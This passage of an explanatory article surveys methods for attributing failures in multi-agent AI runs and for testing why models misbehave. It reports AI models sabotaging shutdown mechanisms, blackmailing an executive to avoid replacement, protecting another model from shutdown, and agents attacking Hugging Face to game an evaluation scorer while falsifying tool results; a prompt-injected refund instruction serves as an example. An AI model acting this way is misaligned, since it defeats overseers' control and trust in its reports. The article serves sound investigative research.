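*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also starts with a graph. It links two steps only if a model judges the earlier one both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The model then writes corrected versions of the steps and predicts the answer the team would have given. *DCFA* uses a wider definition of the decisive error. If no single correction would have prevented the failure, it chooses the error whose correction reduces the failure most.

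In one log, a team of agents had to find the character missing from a computer program. The browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the coordinating agent passed them on at step 9, and another agent invented a solution from them at step 12. DCFA chose step 12 as the cause of the failure. It measures improvement by how closely the text of the predicted answer matches the correct one, which suits long answers better than this one. The correct answer was a single backtick and the team answered "k", so it is unclear what would count as a partial improvement.

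The table gives the percentage of decisive steps that each method found when it also had the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Does it rerun the agents? | Automatically assembled teams | Hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|
| random guessing | no | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | no | 25.5 | 7.0 |
| DCFA, best of six models | no | 53.2 | 24.1 |
| CHIEF | no | 52.0 | 29.3 |
| FAMAS, as reported in the CHIEF paper | yes, the whole task repeatedly | 23.8 | 41.4 |

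DCFA's two scores come from different models, and its averages over all six models were 44.8% and 20.7%. Xia and colleagues' AgentLocate found up to 38.1% of the decisive steps for the automatically assembled teams without having the correct answers. Its score is still not directly comparable with the others, because the researchers trained it on half of the dataset and tested it on only 40%.

### Imagined and executed corrections

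*Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), sorts attribution methods into data-driven, constraint-guided and causal-inference methods. Another useful distinction is whether a method carries out the correction it evaluates. CHIEF, DCFA and AgentLocate only prompt a language model to predict what would have happened after the correction, so their "counterfactual" results are untested.

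FAMAS reruns the task many times and looks for statistical differences between the runs, but it does not change a chosen step, so it finds correlations. It also used about 432,000 tokens (word fragments that a model reads or writes) per log from the hand-built team, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF. AgenTracer replaces actions and replays the run, but only to produce training examples for a model that diagnoses new failures by reading their logs.

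Xia and colleagues object that replay can be unstable, because changing one step also changes later messages, tool results and coordination between agents. This is a good reason not to trust a single rerun, but a weaker reason to avoid reruns altogether, since the same instability makes the effect of a correction hard to predict without one. Xia and colleagues also found that models that only read logs often wrongly blamed agents that verify or retrieve information, where earlier mistakes first become visible.

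### Choosing the same step again

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that carries out the intervention. It treats a run as a structural causal model in which the language model makes a random choice at each step. To test step k, the tool keeps all earlier steps as recorded, restores the exact state the agent was in, and has the same model choose again. The agent then makes new choices at every later step until the run ends. Repeating this gives a failure rate instead of a single alternative run.

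In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message containing the instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose 20 reruns from each step gave these invented results:

| Step chosen again | Failures in 20 reruns | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: look up the order | 6 | 30% | 15–52% |
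| 2: decide to refund | 7 | 35% | 18–57% |
| 3: issue the refund | 18 | 90% | 70–97% |
| 4: write the confirmation | 20 | 100% | 84–100% |

These are Wilson intervals, which Shah also uses. For a failure rate p in n reruns, the limits are:

```
( p + z²/(2n) ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ),   with z = 1.96
```

Rerunning from step 1, the order lookup, prevents the most failures even though the lookup did no harm, because the rerun also repeats the decision at step 2. Early steps can therefore look influential merely because all later steps are rerun too.

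Comparing neighbouring rows avoids this mistake. A rerun from step 3 keeps the recorded decision to refund, while a rerun from step 2 does not. Keeping that decision raises the failure rate from 35% to 90%, an increase of 55 percentage points (95% interval roughly 25 to 73), so the failure was largely settled at step 2. Keeping the recorded action at step 1 raises the rate by only 5 points, which could easily be chance.

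Shah uses a different rule, the "point of commitment", which selects the latest step where choosing again still has a statistically detectable effect. The selected step can depend on the number of reruns. With 20 reruns, the 10-point effect at step 3 is too small to detect with Shah's method for differences, so the rule selects step 2. With 200 reruns and the same failure rates, the effect would be detectable and the rule would select step 3.

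### Tests with known causes

Shah tested the tool on artificial systems with known causes. In a three-step system where the middle step was decisive, the tool identified that step and found no significant effect after it.

In another system, failure required two steps to both go wrong. The reported total effect is 1 − q² = 0.91, which implies that each step goes wrong with probability q = 0.3 when redrawn. Redrawing from the first step onward lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.09, and redrawing from the second lowers it to 0.3. These effects, 0.91 and 0.70, add up to more than the total, so the tool also estimates Shapley values, which divide the total among the steps. Keeping one step's mistake adds 0.21 to the probability of failure if the other step is redrawn and 0.70 if the other mistake is kept, so each step's share should be (0.21 + 0.70)/2 = 0.455. The tool estimated 0.44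 and 0.45 for these two steps, and about 0 for an irrelevant third step.

These tests show that the calculations work on very small systems. Shah does not report how accurately the tool finds causes in real logs such as those in Who&When. The demonstrations also use simulated tools, because rerunning a real support agent could issue real refunds.

Letting the model choose again also cannot reveal a mistake that it makes every time. If the agent always obeys the instruction hidden in the message, every rerun fails and no step appears to matter. The decision to refund would still be a decisive error, because a correct decision would have prevented the failure. To find it, a developer can use the tool's other interventions, which force a chosen action, replace the result of a tool call, edit the message history or switch to a different model.

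### How much likelier was failure?

Whether the braking robot would have braked is a question with a yes-or-no answer. A language-model agent, however, may take the same action in the same state and succeed in one run but fail in the next. Rerunning the agent therefore shows how much an action raised the probability of failure, but not whether this particular run would have succeeded without it.

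In principle, an analyst could get a yes-or-no answer by treating every random draw as an exogenous variable and holding it fixed. But changing a step changes the text the model reads, so the old random numbers then apply to different choices. Shah considers it hard to match random numbers across diverging runs and leaves the problem for later work. Hosted models can also answer the same request differently even with deliberate randomness turned off, because of how shared computers group requests and round numbers.

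Failure rates still limit the possible share of failures that choosing again would have avoided. Suppose the true failure rate in the refund example is 90% when a run keeps the recorded decision at step 2 and 35% when it chooses again. Imagine 100 pairs of runs, one of each kind, with all other randomness the same within a pair. Of the runs that keep the decision, 90 fail. At most 35 of their partners also fail, so choosing again would have avoided at least 55 of the 90 failures, or 61%. Only 65 partners succeed, so it would have avoided at most 65 of the 90, or 72%. More reruns cannot narrow this range, because we never observe both runs in a pair.

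Raising the probability of failure is also different from being an actual cause. An agent may choose a tool that fails 10% of the time over one that fails 50% of the time, and the chosen tool may then fail. The choice made failure less likely, yet the failure happened through that choice. In the rock-throwing story, if Suzy might have missed, Billy's throw made the bottle more likely to break, but Suzy's rock broke it. To tell such cases apart, an investigator still has to trace what happened in the recorded run.

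### Testing a motive by changing the prompt

Even if an investigator finds the step where a model misbehaved, several motives may explain it. In experiments by Palisade Research, models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model might have been trying to survive or to finish the maths.

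Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) tested these explanations by changing the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Expected if the model mainly wants to survive | Expected if it mainly wants to finish the task as instructed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| obeying the shutdown takes priority over the task | it may still resist | it stops resisting | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting |
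| shut down only after finishing the task | it still resists | it complies | the models complied |

The second change is especially informative because the model still faces a shutdown but no longer has an unfinished task. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour in this setting better than a survival drive. They found that the behaviour had too many other possible explanations to be good evidence of self-preservation, but they did not rule it out.

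In the comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a critic argued that a model may recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. The instruction would then stop the behaviour without removing the reasoning behind it. One of the researchers replied that a goal taken from the prompt is much less dangerous than one the model brings to every task, because developers can change the prompt. The critic thought the difference mattered less, since a model could work out again that avoiding shutdown is useful whenever it received a new goal.

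Other experiments suggest that clearer instructions are not always enough. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* describes a Palisade prompt that told models to allow the shutdown even if their task was incomplete, and to prioritize this over every other instruction. Stricter prompts mostly reduced resistance, but o3 still resisted at times, and Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, found that the instruction's wording and position both mattered. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most general instructions. A result from one wording may therefore not hold for another with seemingly the same meaning.

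The setting matters too. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no sabotage for self-preservation when prompts did not stress the goal's importance. Another team used no such language and found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials in one condition. That experiment tested whether models protect each other, so it does not contradict the self-preservation result, but it shows that some kinds of shutdown resistance can occur without emphasis on a goal.

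### Why a chain of thought is not a proof

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This chain of thought resembles a derivation, since it starts from facts in the prompt and leads to a decision. However, the model's action does not have to follow from its written reasons by a fixed rule, as a statement in a proof tree must follow from others. The model computes each word from all the preceding text, using internal values that it does not write down, so a reason that affected the action may never appear in the text.

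A chain of thought can therefore be logically sound without being faithful, where "faithful" means that it reflects what led to the action. A model might write a valid argument for a decision it would have made anyway. It might also make a logical error that caused its decision, in which case the faulty argument is the better explanation. Checking the logic cannot show whether an argument caused the decision. An investigator can instead edit a written reason and see whether the action changes. If it does, the text affected the action, but it may still omit other influences.

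The shutdown experiments give some support for one chain of thought. Gemini's reasoning often treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle, which led the DeepMind researchers to hypothesize that the model was trying to complete its main task. Changing the prompt then had the effects this hypothesis predicted.

In another case, the models' written reasons did not settle why they acted as they did. A commenter on the DeepMind post quoted an Anthropic study in which most models blackmailed an executive when faced with replacement, even without an explicit goal. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, some doubted the description of their replacement, and some made up an ethical rule that allowed the blackmail. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive, faulty reasoning or suspicion of the test.

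### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack and had to rely heavily on the agents' written reasoning. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* through METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

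Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers to the evaluation. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and were confident of this. They had also found a way to produce the expected answers, but believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained improperly, so they had little reason to steal them. According to the investigators, OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The motive therefore depended on a false belief, which investigators could learn about only from the agents' own words.

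About 700 agents took part. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help their peers. This evidence is stronger than one agent's account because it combines private reasoning, messages and actions from many runs. However, many agents read the same messages, so their similar statements do not independently confirm each other.

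The record also had weaknesses. Agents had falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts (about 7%). The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed others. The agents showed little tendency to alter their written reasoning. Because there was so much text, Wijk and colleagues also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

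The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. This prevented them from rerunning that model's decisions or testing its motives with different prompts, as DeepMind had done with Gemini. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for that further work, which would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's planned remedies address its causes. METR expects a full investigation of this kind to take weeks or months.
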